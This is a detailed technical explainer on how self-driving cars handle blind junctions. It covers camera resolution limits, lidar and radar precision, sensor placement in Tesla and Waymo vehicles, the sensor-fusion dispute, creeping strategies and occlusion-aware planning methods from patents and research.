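A wrong guess about the car's real height can cause a larger error than mismeasuring its image by one pixel. If the software mistakes the saloon for an SUV 1.8 metres tall, it will place the car 142 metres away and predict that it will arrive in 9 seconds. Recognising the type of vehicle prevents most such errors, but an image only 10 pixels tall shows little detail to identify it by.

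The software can also estimate distance from the point where the approaching car's tyres meet the road. From a camera 1.2 metres up, that point is only 0.58 degrees below the horizon. If the car carrying the camera tilts by 0.1 degrees as its suspension settles, and the software doesn't correct for it, the estimate could be anywhere from 101 to 142 metres. The software can't triangulate from two cameras, because only the pillar camera has a useful view in that direction.

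### Why speed is harder to see than distance

As a car approaches, its image grows. A car of width *W* at distance *D* spans an angle of about *W* ÷ *D*, so at speed *v* the angle grows at

growth rate = *W* × *v* ÷ *D*²

The apparent width of a car 1.8 metres wide, 118 metres away and approaching at 35 mph (15.6 metres per second) grows by 0.0020 radians per second. This rate is inversely proportional to the square of the distance, so it is four times higher at half the distance. A distant car therefore seems to stay almost the same size for several seconds and then grow quickly.

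People can't see growth that slow. *Scaling of relative velocity between vehicles* (Hoffmann and Mortimer, 1996) puts the threshold for drivers closing on another vehicle at about 0.003 radians per second. Setting the growth rate to that value gives the distance at which a driver can start to judge speed from the growth.

| Approaching vehicle | Growth becomes noticeable at | Time gap at that point | Standard view for a left turn |
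|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 25 mph | 82 m (269 ft) | 7.3 s | 84 m |
| Car at 35 mph | 97 m (318 ft) | 6.2 s | 118 m |
| Car at 45 mph | 110 m (360 ft) | 5.5 s | 151 m |
| Motorcycle at 35 mph, 0.8 m wide | 65 m (212 ft) | 4.1 s | 118 m |

In every row, drivers under the standard have to choose a gap before they can see how fast the approaching car's image is growing. This is probably one reason they rely more on distance than on speed. The faster a car is going, the less time remains between its speed becoming noticeable and its arrival. The threshold is for drivers following another vehicle rather than waiting at a junction, so the distances are approximate.

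A camera has no fixed threshold of this kind, but it records the same small change. On the newer Tesla camera, the car's image is 28 pixels wide and widens by 3.7 pixels per second. In the first half-second, the image widens by 2.0 pixels if the car is going 35 mph and by 2.6 pixels if it is going 45 mph. The software has to measure that 0.6-pixel difference to tell a car at the speed limit from one going well above it. On the older camera, the difference is under 0.3 pixels.

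Good software can measure changes smaller than a pixel by combining many points along the car's outline over about a dozen frames. If it measures the growth of the car's image over half a second to within a quarter of a pixel, it will estimate the speed as between 31 and 39 mph. With an error of one full pixel, the estimate could be from 18 to 51 mph.

Software can also estimate the time gap without distance or speed, by dividing the car's width in the image by the rate at which that width is growing. On the newer camera that is 28 pixels ÷ 3.7 pixels per second, or 7.5 seconds. The car's real width cancels out, so the method works the same way for a saloon and a lorry. But it is very sensitive to the growth rate, so an error of one pixel per second in either direction changes the answer to 5.9 or 10.3 seconds on the newer camera, and to 4.7 or 19 seconds on the older one.

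A network trained end to end may never do these calculations, but it has the same limit because it receives only these pixels.

Watching for two seconds makes it easy to tell a car at 35 mph from one at 45 mph, because the first car's image grows by 10 pixels and the second's by nearly 15. But by then the slower car is only 5.5 seconds away. To track it for two seconds and still have 7.5 seconds left, the camera needs to detect it at 149 metres (490 feet). At the parked vans, the waiting car only has to creep forward a fraction of an inch more for its camera to see that far, provided the road is straight and clear.

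At night, headlights make an approaching car easier to detect but in some ways harder to measure. Two headlights 1.35 metres apart appear 21 pixels apart in the newer camera's image. The software can use this spacing in the same way as the car's width, unless glare merges the headlights into one blob or the vehicle is a motorcycle with a single headlight.

### The old 80-metre rating

Tesla once rated its forward-looking side cameras at 80 metres, according to a TechRepublic guide from the years when Teslas still had a radar. A car approaching at 35 mph covers that distance in 5.1 seconds, which is well short of the standard for a left turn. The radar reached 160 metres but faced straight ahead, so Tesla lost no information about cross traffic at a stop sign when it dropped radar in 2021.

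The cameras could detect vehicles beyond their rated range. *Tesla doubles HW3 side cameras' viewing range for oncoming traffic* (Zlatev, 2023) reports that in May 2023 the owner Chuck Cook tested a new version of FSD on a car with the older cameras, and it first detected approaching vehicles at up to 623 feet (190 metres). The usual limit was 400 to 600 feet, depending on the side and the conditions. The cameras hadn't changed, so the improvement came from software. This was one owner's test of when a vehicle first appeared on the display, and it doesn't show how well the system judged the vehicle's speed.

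At 190 metres a saloon is about 6 pixels tall on the older camera. If the newer one also needs 6 pixels to detect a saloon, it should do so at 320 to 430 metres in good light, depending on its field of view. Tesla doesn't seem to publish a current range for the side cameras, and some cars may have different ones, since Electrek reports that a Tesla hacker found a reference to another new sensor in the firmware. Even so, the current cameras should easily detect a car 118 metres away in daylight with a clear view, though they are weak at measuring its speed at that distance.

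### The same car measured by lidar and radar

Lidar can reach that far too. Waymo (2020) gives a range of more than 300 metres for the lidar on its Jaguars. 刘 reports that Huawei's latest car lidar recognises an obstacle 30 centimetres tall at 162 metres, and that RoboSense sells one with a maximum range of 600 metres. If a lidar sends a pulse every 0.1 degrees, the pulses are 21 centimetres apart at 118 metres, and about 60 of them hit the front of the car.

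A lidar's maximum range usually applies to surfaces that reflect well. TeslaMagz reports Musk's objection that lidar has trouble with black tyres at night because they reflect too little light. He is right that dark surfaces are a weakness, but lidar supplies its own light and works slightly better at night, without the sun. Its range is roughly proportional to the square root of the surface's reflectivity, so a lidar that reaches 300 metres on a surface reflecting 80 percent of the light would reach only 106 metres on one reflecting 10 percent. A black car at 118 metres could be out of range, so the range at 10 percent reflectivity is the figure that matters in a lidar's specification.

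When enough light returns, lidar measures distance very accurately. Waymo (2026) describes its short-range lidars as having "centimeter-scale" accuracy, and the company has since claimed millimetre precision for its lidar in general. Even with an error of 3 centimetres in each, two measurements half a second apart give the car's speed to within about 0.2 mph. The real speed error is probably somewhat larger, because successive pulses hit different parts of the car.

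A radar's precision in speed depends on how long it listens. It can separate two speeds that differ by

wavelength ÷ (2 × listening time)

A 77-gigahertz radar has a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres, so a single 20-millisecond measurement can separate speeds about 0.1 metres per second (0.2 mph) apart. With a typical bandwidth of 1 gigahertz, the radar can also separate distances 15 centimetres apart.

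Radar is weakest at measuring direction. If a radar can only separate objects that are at least 1 degree apart, then objects 118 metres away must be about 2 metres apart to be separated, which makes it hard to tell two side-by-side vehicles from one. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told the podcast Cheeky Pint in March 2026 that radar has much lower resolution than lidar but works far better in fog, snow and heavy rain.

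The table compares the sensors after each has tracked the example car for half a second. The errors are illustrative and apply to a clear view in good conditions.

| Sensor | Error in distance | Estimated speed | Estimated time gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer side camera, one-pixel error | 5 m | 18–51 mph | 5.2–14.6 s |
| Newer side camera, quarter-pixel error | 1.3 m | 31–39 mph | 6.8–8.5 s |
| Lidar, 3 cm error | 0.03 m | 34.8–35.2 mph | 7.5 s |
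| Radar, 77 GHz | 0.15 m | 34.8–35.2 mph | 7.5 s |

With good software, the camera might overestimate the gap by a second, during which the approaching car travels about 50 feet. A camera-only car can compensate by watching for longer or requiring an extra second in the gap. It will then reject some gaps that a car with radar could safely use, and it may wait noticeably longer on a busy road. If its software is worse or its view is poor, a reasonable margin may not be enough.

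None of these sensors can tell whether the other driver is about to accelerate.

### Waymo's sensors and where they are

Waymo's sixth-generation system, used in the electric Ojai and planned for the Hyundai Ioniq 5, has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. The previous system had 29 cameras and five lidars (both sets of numbers are from Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*). According to Waymo (2024), the new system's sensors give overlapping views in all directions, up to 500 metres away.

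Waymo was able to remove more than half the cameras because the new ones have 17-megapixel sensors. With a 90-degree lens, such a camera would record nearly 60 pixels per degree, about the same resolution as the centre of human vision. Waymo doesn't give the actual field of view, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

At a blind junction, the position of the sensors matters more than their number. The older Jaguars have one lidar on the roof, with a view down over the surroundings, and four smaller "perimeter" lidars around the sides. Waymo also gave them "peripheral" cameras to reduce the blind spots caused by parked cars and large vehicles. With these cameras, the car can see around a truck in front when deciding whether to overtake. For the newer system, Waymo says only that the short-range lidars are "strategically placed" and that the microphones surround the dome on the roof.

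So Waymo's cars probably have two separate advantages over a Tesla at the stop sign. They have sensors closer to the corners of the body, and some of those measure distance or speed directly. We can separate the two advantages by calculating what would change if the sensors were swapped, using the setbacks and errors from the earlier examples.

| Sensor and position | Intrusion past the vans before it has the full view | Error in the time gap after half a second |
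|---|---|---|
| Camera in the B-pillar | 8.6 ft | about 1 s |
| Lidar in the B-pillar | 8.6 ft | under 0.1 s |
| Camera in the bumper corner | 0.4 ft | about 1 s |
| Lidar in the bumper corner | 0.4 ft | under 0.1 s |

At this junction, moving a camera would help a Tesla more than adding a lidar to the pillar. Waiting for a larger gap can make up for a one-second timing error, but not for having 8 feet of bonnet in the traffic lane. At an open junction with fast traffic, or on a foggy night, a side-facing radar could easily be the better choice.

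Corner sensors don't remove the problem entirely, and Waymo's cars have still had collisions in which something blocked the view.

### Detecting a car that is still hidden

Ranging sensors occasionally detect something behind an obstruction. Dolgov said on Cheeky Pint that a Waymo in San Francisco was edging around a stopped bus when lidars around its lower body sent pulses under the bus and received a few weak returns from the moving feet of a person on the far side. The software recognised a pedestrian from these returns, and the car slowed down before the person emerged. Dolgov had at first suspected that the detection was noise or coincidence, because "we don't see through stuff".

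This would rarely help at the parked vans. The lidar's pulses crossed the width of one bus, about 2.5 metres. To detect a car 118 metres up the road from behind the vans, a pulse would have to travel under the whole row, and the vans' wheels would block it.

Radar can do better by bouncing its signal off a wall. A flat wall, even a brick one, reflects radio waves of this wavelength partly like a mirror. The geometry is the same as for the shop window in the previous section, so a radar 10 feet behind the vans' edge could detect a car about 50 feet up the near lane, which is one second away at 35 mph.

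*Seeing Around Street Corners* (Scheiner et al., 2020) showed that the kind of radar carmakers could mass-produce can detect and track hidden pedestrians and cyclists outdoors. It used a neural network trained to find them from echoes that had bounced off house fronts and parked cars. The method requires the position of the reflecting surface, because the echo seems to come from a point behind it. Without that position, software could place a cyclist inside the building opposite. The method also needs a suitable surface at the right angle, and tests with pedestrians and cyclists don't show how early it would detect a car at 35 mph.

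Sound bends around corners and reflects off walls too. In *Hearing What You Cannot See*, Schulz and colleagues (2021) put an array of microphones on the roof of a research car and parked it near blind junctions. Their software used the pattern of directions that sound arrived from to determine whether a vehicle was approaching and from which side. With the car stationary, it was right 92 percent of the time. It matched the accuracy of a camera-based detector more than a second earlier, because the camera could not detect the vehicle until it came into view.

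While the research car was moving, accuracy fell to 84 percent, even when the researchers trained and tested the software in the same type of surroundings. The software also did worse at junctions with different walls. The method suits a car waiting at a junction, which is stationary at least some of the time, but the microphones give a direction and no distance or speed. Cyclists make almost no noise. Waymo's cars already carry microphones, and Waymo says they often reveal which way a siren is travelling before the vehicle is in view, but it doesn't claim that they detect ordinary cars.

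Radio messages between vehicles would help more than any of these methods. A car with a suitable transmitter broadcasts its position, speed and direction about ten times a second. A car waiting at the stop sign can receive these messages even when a van blocks its view, so it doesn't have to measure the approaching car's speed. In 2014 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that two warnings using such messages, one for junctions and one for left turns, could prevent up to 592,000 crashes and save 1,083 lives a year in the United States.

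That estimate assumes that nearly every vehicle has a transmitter. The agency proposed requiring them in new cars but formally dropped the plan in 2023, and few American cars have them. If one vehicle in ten transmits, a message is a very good reason to wait, but the other nine send nothing when they are hidden. Satellite positioning is also less accurate between tall buildings, where a message might place a car on the wrong street.

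### The dispute between Waymo and Musk

In a talk in August 2026, Dolgov argued that the safety of camera-only driving levels off too early. He also said that each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, takes about ten times as much work as the last. A company that picks the technology with the fastest early progress may therefore see it stall before it is good enough to drive without a person. According to Electrek, he also showed a Waymo with a tree branch stuck to it that its wipers couldn't remove. The car used its other sensors to drive itself back to the depot.

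Later that month, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) repeated the argument, saying it is now clear from the data that safe driverless operation at scale takes more than cameras. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said that AI can't do much about what the car can't see, and that the models had much better visibility with all three types of sensor than with one or more removed.

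The 200 million miles show that Waymo's cars can drive without a person when they have lidar and radar, but not how the same cars would do without those sensors. The comparison Thirumalai described is closer to the right test, but he gave no figures, and "visibility" could mean many things. Waymo also has a commercial interest in the answer. Comparing Waymo's crash rate with Tesla's can't answer the question either, because Tesla had only 380,000 driverless miles by August and the two companies differ in their maps, software and camera positions as well as their sensors.

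Musk argues that extra sensors make a car less safe. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked in an August 2025 post quoted by Electrek (2025). He called this "sensor contention" and said that Tesla had switched off its radars to increase safety. The same article reports that Tesla's engineers had tried to persuade him to keep radar.

This has some merit, because older car radars had such poor resolution that a drinks can on the road could look like an obstacle, and a car that relied on them would brake for no reason. According to TeslaMagz, Musk has also said that Tesla built a high-resolution radar for some Model S and Model X cars and turned it off because it couldn't compare with cameras.

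Dolgov told Cheeky Pint that Waymo combines the data from its sensors instead of choosing between separate conclusions from each one. Each type of sensor has its own encoder, a network that turns raw measurements into features, and a single model combines those features. The model can learn, for example, to give the camera less weight when the sun is shining into it. A badly trained model could still give the wrong sensor too much weight, so combining the data early reduces Musk's problem of deciding which sensor to trust but doesn't remove it.

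At a stop sign, disagreement between sensors is also fairly harmless. If the cameras measure a gap of eight seconds and the radar measures six, the software can plan for six. If the radar was wrong, the car waits a little longer than necessary. Braking for a false echo on a motorway is much more dangerous, because a lorry behind may hit the car.

Musk said sensor contention was why "Waymos can't drive on highways". Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on highways since 2024 with an employee behind the wheel. By February 2026, Waymo listed a growing network of freeways as part of its driverless service, so the example no longer supports his argument.

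His best argument may be cost. As Miller notes, cameras are cheaper than lidar, and serving the American ride-hailing market would take millions of vehicles. But the price difference is shrinking. A lidar cost as much as $75,000 when Tesla chose its approach in the mid-2010s, while 刘 puts the price of a current RoboSense unit for the carmaker BYD at 1,400 to 2,000 yuan, roughly $200 to $280. Electrek has heard that a complete Waymo will soon cost around $60,000, some $20,000 more than a Tesla robotaxi. A robotaxi could earn back the difference if the extra sensors let it operate for longer hours.

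Regulators may partly decide which sensors companies use. 刘 reports that China's new safety requirements for cars that drive themselves while the person at the wheel looks away don't allow them to rely on one type of sensor. The requirements also set a minimum detection range of 130 metres ahead but only 9 metres to each side. A vehicle at 35 mph covers 9 metres in 0.6 seconds, so a car could meet that rule and still be unable to join a main road safely.

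In an October 2026 remark about grey kittens on grey tarmac, Musk conceded that Tesla's Robotaxi struggles to see pets at night, a weakness that lidar largely avoids. Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk admits Tesla Robotaxi struggles to see pets at night. Lidar doesn't* that the Austin service had just extended its closing time from 10 to 11 p.m., still an hour earlier than at its launch in June 2025. Waymo runs at all hours in San Francisco.

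At night, a car approaching the junction with its headlights on is among the brightest things in the image. But on an unlit main road, the camera might record almost nothing of a cyclist without lights, or a car whose driver forgot to switch them on, until they came within range of a street lamp or the waiting car's own lights. A side-facing lidar or radar could detect either of them as soon as the line of sight was clear.

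## Creeping forward and deciding when to go

A car at a blind junction has to move forward before it can see whether traffic is coming. Creeping means moving slowly enough that the car can still stop short of the traffic's path. The software then has to decide how much of the road can remain unseen when the car pulls out.

### From the stop line to the commit point

The sequence is much the same as a careful driver's:

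1. The car stops at the line and yields to everything already in view.
2. Its software works out which stretches of the main road are hidden and what could be on them.
3. The car rolls forward at a speed from which it can stop before its nose reaches the path of cross traffic.
4. The software checks both directions again with the longer view.
5. If the time gap is long enough on both sides, the car goes. Otherwise it waits, or creeps on if it still has room.

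The speed in step 3 depends on how far the car travels while its software reacts and its brakes work:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

A car creeping at 1 m/s (2.2 mph) takes 0.67 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of half a second and braking at 3 m/s². It covers 0.5 metres before the brakes act and 0.17 metres while braking.

| Creeping speed | Stopping distance |
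|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s (1.1 mph) | 0.29 m |
| 1 m/s (2.2 mph) | 0.67 m |
| 1.5 m/s (3.4 mph) | 1.13 m |
| 2 m/s (4.5 mph) | 1.67 m |

At these speeds, a car covers most of its stopping distance during the reaction time. For a car creeping at 1 m/s, braking twice as hard shortens the stopping distance by 8 centimetres, while cutting the reaction time to 0.2 seconds shortens it by 30 centimetres.

At the roomier hedge corner, a car with B-pillar cameras gets its full view when its bumper is about 0.54 metres from the side of a vehicle in the middle of the near lane. At 1 m/s it needs 0.67 metres to stop, so it passes the commit point before it gets that view. At 0.5 m/s it travels 0.25 metres in the half-second it needs to measure an approaching car's speed and another 0.29 metres while stopping, which uses all 0.54 metres. The simplest solution is to stop a second time when the camera is level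 with the hedge and look for as long as necessary. A camera in the bumper corner would get the full view with about 3 metres left, so the exact creeping speed would hardly matter.

Even from that second stop, a car that sets off at an average driver's 1.46 m/s² has less than half a second before it can no longer stop short of the other vehicle's path. After that, braking would probably leave it stopped in the lane, so speeding up to clear the lane is usually the better response to an unexpected hazard.

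At the parked vans, no creeping speed lets a B-pillar camera see far enough up the near lane while the car can still stop short of traffic. The path of a vehicle in that lane begins 0.9 metres beyond the vans, so a car creeping at 1 m/s must begin stopping by the time its nose is 0.24 metres past them. At that point, the camera can see only about 3 metres up the lane.

### Putting a number on "probably clear"

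Software can estimate how likely it is that a hidden stretch of road contains a vehicle. The usual model assumes that vehicles arrive independently of each other at a steady average rate (a Poisson process):

probability of at least one vehicle = 1 − exp(−flow × hidden length ÷ speed)

Suppose 300 vehicles an hour use the near lane at 15 m/s, close to the example's 35 mph. That is an average of one vehicle every 12 seconds, or every 180 metres. A hidden stretch of 60 metres therefore contains 0.33 vehicles on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.33), or about 28 percent. If the same length is hidden on the other side, with the same traffic, the chance of at least one hidden vehicle across both sides is 49 percent.

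The table shows how the chance for one direction falls as a camera approaches the hedge corner. It counts only the 118 metres of road that the US standard requires the car to see.

| Camera's distance short of the corner | Road in view | Road still hidden | Chance of a hidden vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 cm | 9 m | 109 m | 45% |
| 100 cm | 15 m | 103 m | 44% |
| 50 cm | 27 m | 91 m | 40% |
| 22 cm | 58 m | 60 m | 28% |
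| 15 cm | 83 m | 35 m | 18% |
| 12 cm | 103 m | 15 m | 8% |
| 10 cm | 123 m | none | 0% |

The first 1.8 metres of creeping reduce the chance from 45 to 28 percent, and the last 12 centimetres reduce it to zero. A planner that stops 12 centimetres early therefore misses more than half of the benefit.

Waiting in one place doesn't lower the figure. Any vehicle in the hidden 60 metres comes into view within four seconds, but by then others may have entered that stretch from farther up the road. The 58 metres of empty road in view show only that the hidden stretch was empty a few seconds ago.

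On a quiet road with 20 vehicles an hour, the same 60 metres hold a vehicle only 2.2 percent of the time. A car that pulled out regardless of traffic would find them empty about 98 times in 100, which is probably why many people come to trust junctions they can't see into. Traffic lights further up the road make this calculation unreliable, because they release vehicles in bunches with long empty periods between them.

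The 28 percent is the chance that a vehicle is present, not the chance of a crash, since the vehicle may be far enough away or its driver may brake. To estimate the chance of a crash from that figure, the software needs a model of what the hidden driver would do.

### Tesla's visibility network and what replaced it

Tesla used to describe this part of its software fairly openly. Its 2021 release notes for FSD version 10.6, reproduced by Not a Tesla App, list a "new visibility network with 18.5% less mean relative error". The notes don't define "visibility network", but it presumably estimated how much of the surroundings the cameras could see, which is the second step of the procedure. The same release reduced the error in the estimated speed of crossing vehicles by 21 percent.

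In August 2022, version 10.69 of Tesla's FSD Beta enabled "creeping for visibility" at any junction where something might cross the car's path, with or without signs or lights, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Beta v10.69 Release Notes*. Tesla also adjusted the creeping speed so that the car would stop more smoothly when "protecting for potentially occluded objects". So by then the planner explicitly allowed for possible vehicles in areas hidden from view.

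The same update gave a memory to the network that marks which parts of the surrounding space are occupied, by having it use video instead of single images. Tesla said this made the network robust to "temporary occlusions". If a passing lorry hides a cyclist for a second, such a network can keep the cyclist in its model. Like the memory in Tesla's virtual-camera patent, this helps only with road users that the cameras have already recorded. Tesla also let the car press the accelerator as sharply as a person would when it had to pull out in front of fast traffic.

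Version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, replaced much of this with a single network trained end to end on video of human driving. By October 2024 Tesla was extending the approach to highways, according to Tesla Oracle's *FSD 12.5.6*. With separate modules, an engineer could look up how much road the software estimated was hidden and how the creeping rule used that estimate. A single network learns to creep from the driving videos, and it may not contain a number that corresponds to the 28 percent.

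Training a network simply to copy human drivers could also teach it to pull out of a blind junction while its own view is still blocked. The training video shows only what the cameras recorded, and the driver may have been leaning forward to see farther. At the hedge, a leaning driver can see the full 118 metres, while the pillar camera, 0.6 to 0.8 metres farther back, has a view of only 16 to 20 metres.

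Reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error against a score, could correct this if the training includes hidden cars that sometimes emerge. Theunisse (2024), in *Evaluating Set-based Occlusion-Aware Planners in Traffic Scenarios with Perception Uncertainties*, a master's thesis from Delft, describes an earlier planner trained this way that still had many collisions in simulation. But a later version whose score accounted for risk had significantly fewer.

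Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, argue that the difficulty is more basic, because a network learns to connect dangerous objects in its images with safe actions, and a hidden car isn't in the images. That seems a bit too pessimistic, because the van hiding the car is in the images, and a network can learn to creep forward when there is a van at a corner. But they are right that it is hard to prove a network has learned this for every kind of corner.

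Tesla's notes for version 14 mostly describe training. Tesla Oracle's *FSD v14.3.1 (2026.2.9.7)* lists an upgraded reinforcement-learning stage and a vision encoder with better understanding of "rare and low-visibility scenarios", which could mean fog, darkness or a blocked view. Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6* adds that Tesla trains on hard examples from customers' cars, and that FSD and the Robotaxi now share one model. Any tendency to pull out too early would therefore also affect cars with nobody supervising.

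Tesla North's *Tesla FSD v15* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Musk described version 15 as a much larger model designed for complex, completely unsupervised driving. According to the release notes quoted in Faisal's *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (2026), it upgrades "every part of the end-to-end driving network", including a new vision encoder trained on millions of internet videos. Tesla doesn't seem to have published how version 15 represents hidden road, how fast it creeps or how much risk it accepts. It may handle blind junctions much better than version 10 did, but the release notes no longer give enough detail to tell.

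### Phantom vehicles

Researchers and other companies have published their methods in more detail. The most direct method is to plan as though there were a vehicle wherever one could be hidden.

*Method of handling occlusions at intersections in operation of autonomous vehicle* (Petroff, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2022), a patent granted to the self-driving company Argo AI, describes how software can identify where a hidden vehicle might be. The software divides the area into a grid and marks each cell as visible or hidden. It then picks points along the centre of the crossing lane and lays a vehicle-sized outline over each one. If every cell under the outline is hidden, a vehicle could fit there, so the software places a phantom vehicle at that point and gives it a speed, such as the speed limit.

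The outline has to match the smallest vehicle that matters. A saloon-sized outline would rule out a hidden vehicle in a gap between two vans, even though a motorcycle could easily be there.

The software then compares the time the car needs to clear the crossing area with the time the phantom needs to reach it. If the car will clear the area first, it carries on. If not, it slows down and checks again as the view improves, until the phantom either disappears or turns out to be real. Past the stop line, the car stays under a fixed low speed. The patent also allows the car to speed up, within the limit, if that would get it through first.

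For how far the software has to check, the patent gives this example formula:

target distance = car's distance to the crossing area × speed of cross traffic ÷ car's speed

If the car is 3 metres away and moving at 1 m/s, with traffic at 15 m/s, the target distance is 45 metres. The formula is easy to apply while the car is rolling towards a junction, but it fails near a stop sign. As the car's speed falls towards zero, the required distance grows without limit, so a stationary car could never see far enough. A planner has to use the acceleration the car is about to apply, as in the earlier sight-distance calculations, and include the time needed to get all the way across. The patent allows for other formulas.

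### Keeping track of where a vehicle could be

A phantom vehicle represents one possibility, while a reachable set covers every position that a hidden vehicle could get to by a given time within assumed limits on its speed and acceleration. If the car's planned path never touches the set, no hidden vehicle that keeps to those limits can hit the car.

In Theunisse's description, the set of places where a hidden vehicle could be starts as all the road out of view. At each update, the software expands the set by the distance a hidden vehicle could have travelled, then removes any road the sensors now show to be empty.

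Suppose a camera at the hedge has a view of 58 metres of empty road until a passing bus blocks it completely for one second. Software that keeps a record of the empty road can calculate that even a car doing 20 m/s has come no closer than 38 metres, instead of having to allow for one right behind the bus.

Theunisse tested the method on a small wheeled robot with a lidar, whereas earlier work had used simulations with perfect data. Remembering which space had been empty saved the robot 2.2 seconds at an intersection. To keep the guarantee with real sensors, the software had to enlarge the set to allow for errors in measurement, position and steering, and for delays. Errors in the boundary between visible and hidden space delayed the robot the most. A camera-only car would probably be delayed more than the robot was, because it has to infer where empty road ends instead of measuring it with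 a lidar.

Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026), in *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, measured how much remembering earlier sensor frames reduces the number of possible hidden road users in ordinary traffic. In eight scenes from Waymo's public driving data, they listed thousands of places where a vehicle or pedestrian could be hiding. They then ruled out each one that would have required the road user to pass through space the sensors had recorded as empty. Increasing the memory from 1 to 20 frames removed 18 percent of the possible hidden vehicles and 22 percent of the possible hidden pedestrians. The reduction for both combined ranged from under 5 percent in one scene to 35 percent in another.

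Vehicles were harder to rule out because they could have come from farther along a stretch of road that had been hidden the whole time. Memory is therefore much more useful for confirming that a pocket behind a bus is empty than for confirming that a lane running out of sight is clear. The parked vans hide a lane in this way, so the benefit there would be near the bottom of the range.

Tan and colleagues also searched for the worst-case path a hidden vehicle could take. In six scenes they found a legal path that would lead to a collision if the car kept to its plan, but in all six the car could still avoid the collision by changing its plan, with some loss of comfort or progress. A planner can therefore check whether the car could still avoid a phantom vehicle, rather than stopping for every possible collision. However, the search tried only a limited number of paths, so it may have missed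 a worse one.

### Adding up the risk

A reachable set doesn't distinguish between a car that is almost certainly absent and one that is probably there. Probabilistic planners instead weight each possibility by its likelihood.

*Probabilistic Risk Metrics for Navigating Occluded Intersections* (McGill, Rosman and colleagues, 2019) describes the Toyota and MIT model that recommends stopping, going or nudging forward. The model divides each lane into short segments and estimates the chance that each segment contains a vehicle and the chance that such a vehicle would cause an incident if the car went now. For hidden segments, the chance that a vehicle is present comes from the same Poisson model that produced the 28 percent figure. For visible segments, it comes from the sensors, with an assumed detection rate of 85 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent.

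The chance of an incident is zero if the other vehicle is too far away to arrive before the car has cleared the junction, and one if it is too close to stop comfortably. In between, the chance falls with distance, at a rate that depends on how attentive the other driver is. The software multiplies the two numbers for each segment and adds up the results. In the trials, the car went if the total was below 0.02, a limit the researchers chose so that the car wouldn't wait for ever.

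That limit is loose because it allows one incident in 50 crossings, although an "incident" can be cutting someone off or following too closely as well as a crash.

When the risk is too high, the car creeps forward at a speed proportional to its distance from the junction. If it starts at 2 m/s from 4 metres away, it slows to 1 m/s at 2 metres and 0.5 m/s at 1 metre. It therefore spends most of its time near the junction, where the view is best. Once it has entered the junction, it may speed up but doesn't stop.

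McGill and colleagues tested this with a one-tenth-scale model car turning left across a loop of six others. They compared it with a simpler rule under which the car went as soon as it detected a large enough gap. They also had an expert control the car's speed remotely using its camera view, with and without software that could override the expert's choice.

| Who decided when to go | Trials | Turns without contact | Average time |
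|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 20 | 90% | 10.0 s |
| Expert, with the risk model overriding | 20 | 85% | 9.7 s |
| Expert, with the gap rule overriding | 20 | 65% | 8.9 s |
| Risk model alone | 30 | 77% | 5.9 s |
| Gap rule alone | 20 | 75% | 3.8 s |

Driving alone, the risk model did no better overall than the gap rule. It was clearly better in faster traffic, where it succeeded in 90 percent of trials against 70 percent for the gap rule. In slower traffic, the risk model succeeded in 70 percent. The gap rule at first collided every time other cars were near, but it reached 80 percent after the researchers increased the gap it required. The trials are too few to rank the methods, but they suggest that a cautious gap rule can do about as well as a sophisticated risk model.

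A larger comparison, in simulation, showed a much bigger difference. Yu, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson (2018), in *Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, scattered thousands of imaginary vehicles with random speeds along the hidden parts of each lane and moved them all forward 1.5 seconds. The planner then chose the acceleration that kept the car away from where they clustered. The tests included unprotected left turns at copies of 73 real junctions in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The planner had 4.8 times fewer collisions than one that considered only the vehicles in view. This is good evidence for taking hidden traffic into account, but it doesn't show that this method is better than a simpler one, because the other planner ignored hidden traffic.

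Wang and colleagues want the software to keep the long-term chance of a collision below a limit that the designer sets. Before each move, the software estimates the chance that the car stays safe by simulating many runs in which hidden pedestrians may step out. The closer this estimate is to the required level, the less the next action may lower it. If the estimate is below that level, the action has to raise it. For example, if the designer requires a 99 percent chance of staying safe and the estimate is 99.5 percent, the car may still give up some safety to make progress. At 98.5 percent, it has to slow down or otherwise reduce the risk.

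Wang and colleagues tested this with pedestrians in a driving simulator, and say it would extend to crossing vehicles. The guarantee depends on how accurately the designer has modeled who might be hidden. If the designer assumes 20 vehicles an hour on a road that carries 300, the software will calculate that it is within its limit when it is actually exceeding it.

### Planning with a way out

In July 2026, Nyberg and Tumova of KTH university in Stockholm and Gautier of Chalmers University of Technology published *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, which describes a planner that combines an optimistic plan with a worst-case check. The planner chooses the best-scoring plan for the likely case, in which visible vehicles move as predicted and nothing emerges from hidden space. Each step must also end in a state from which the car could still avoid every vehicle in the reachable set.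 The planner builds a branching tree of possible speeds over the next five seconds, drops the branches that fail in either the likely case or the worst case, and repeats the process every 0.2 seconds.

The researchers tested it on a single lane running over a crest, where the car's view shrinks from 50 metres to 15. In one version the road beyond was empty, and in the other a stationary vehicle stood just out of sight. They compared three planners:

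- One that ignored hidden space kept its speed and couldn't stop in time.
- One with a safety filter added on top drove normally for two seconds, then braked hard whether or not anything was there.
- The contingency planner slowed down early and smoothly, and could stop for the hidden vehicle without an emergency.

With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², a car can stop within 15 metres only if it is travelling at about 11 m/s or less, so it has to slow down from its target speed of 15 m/s.

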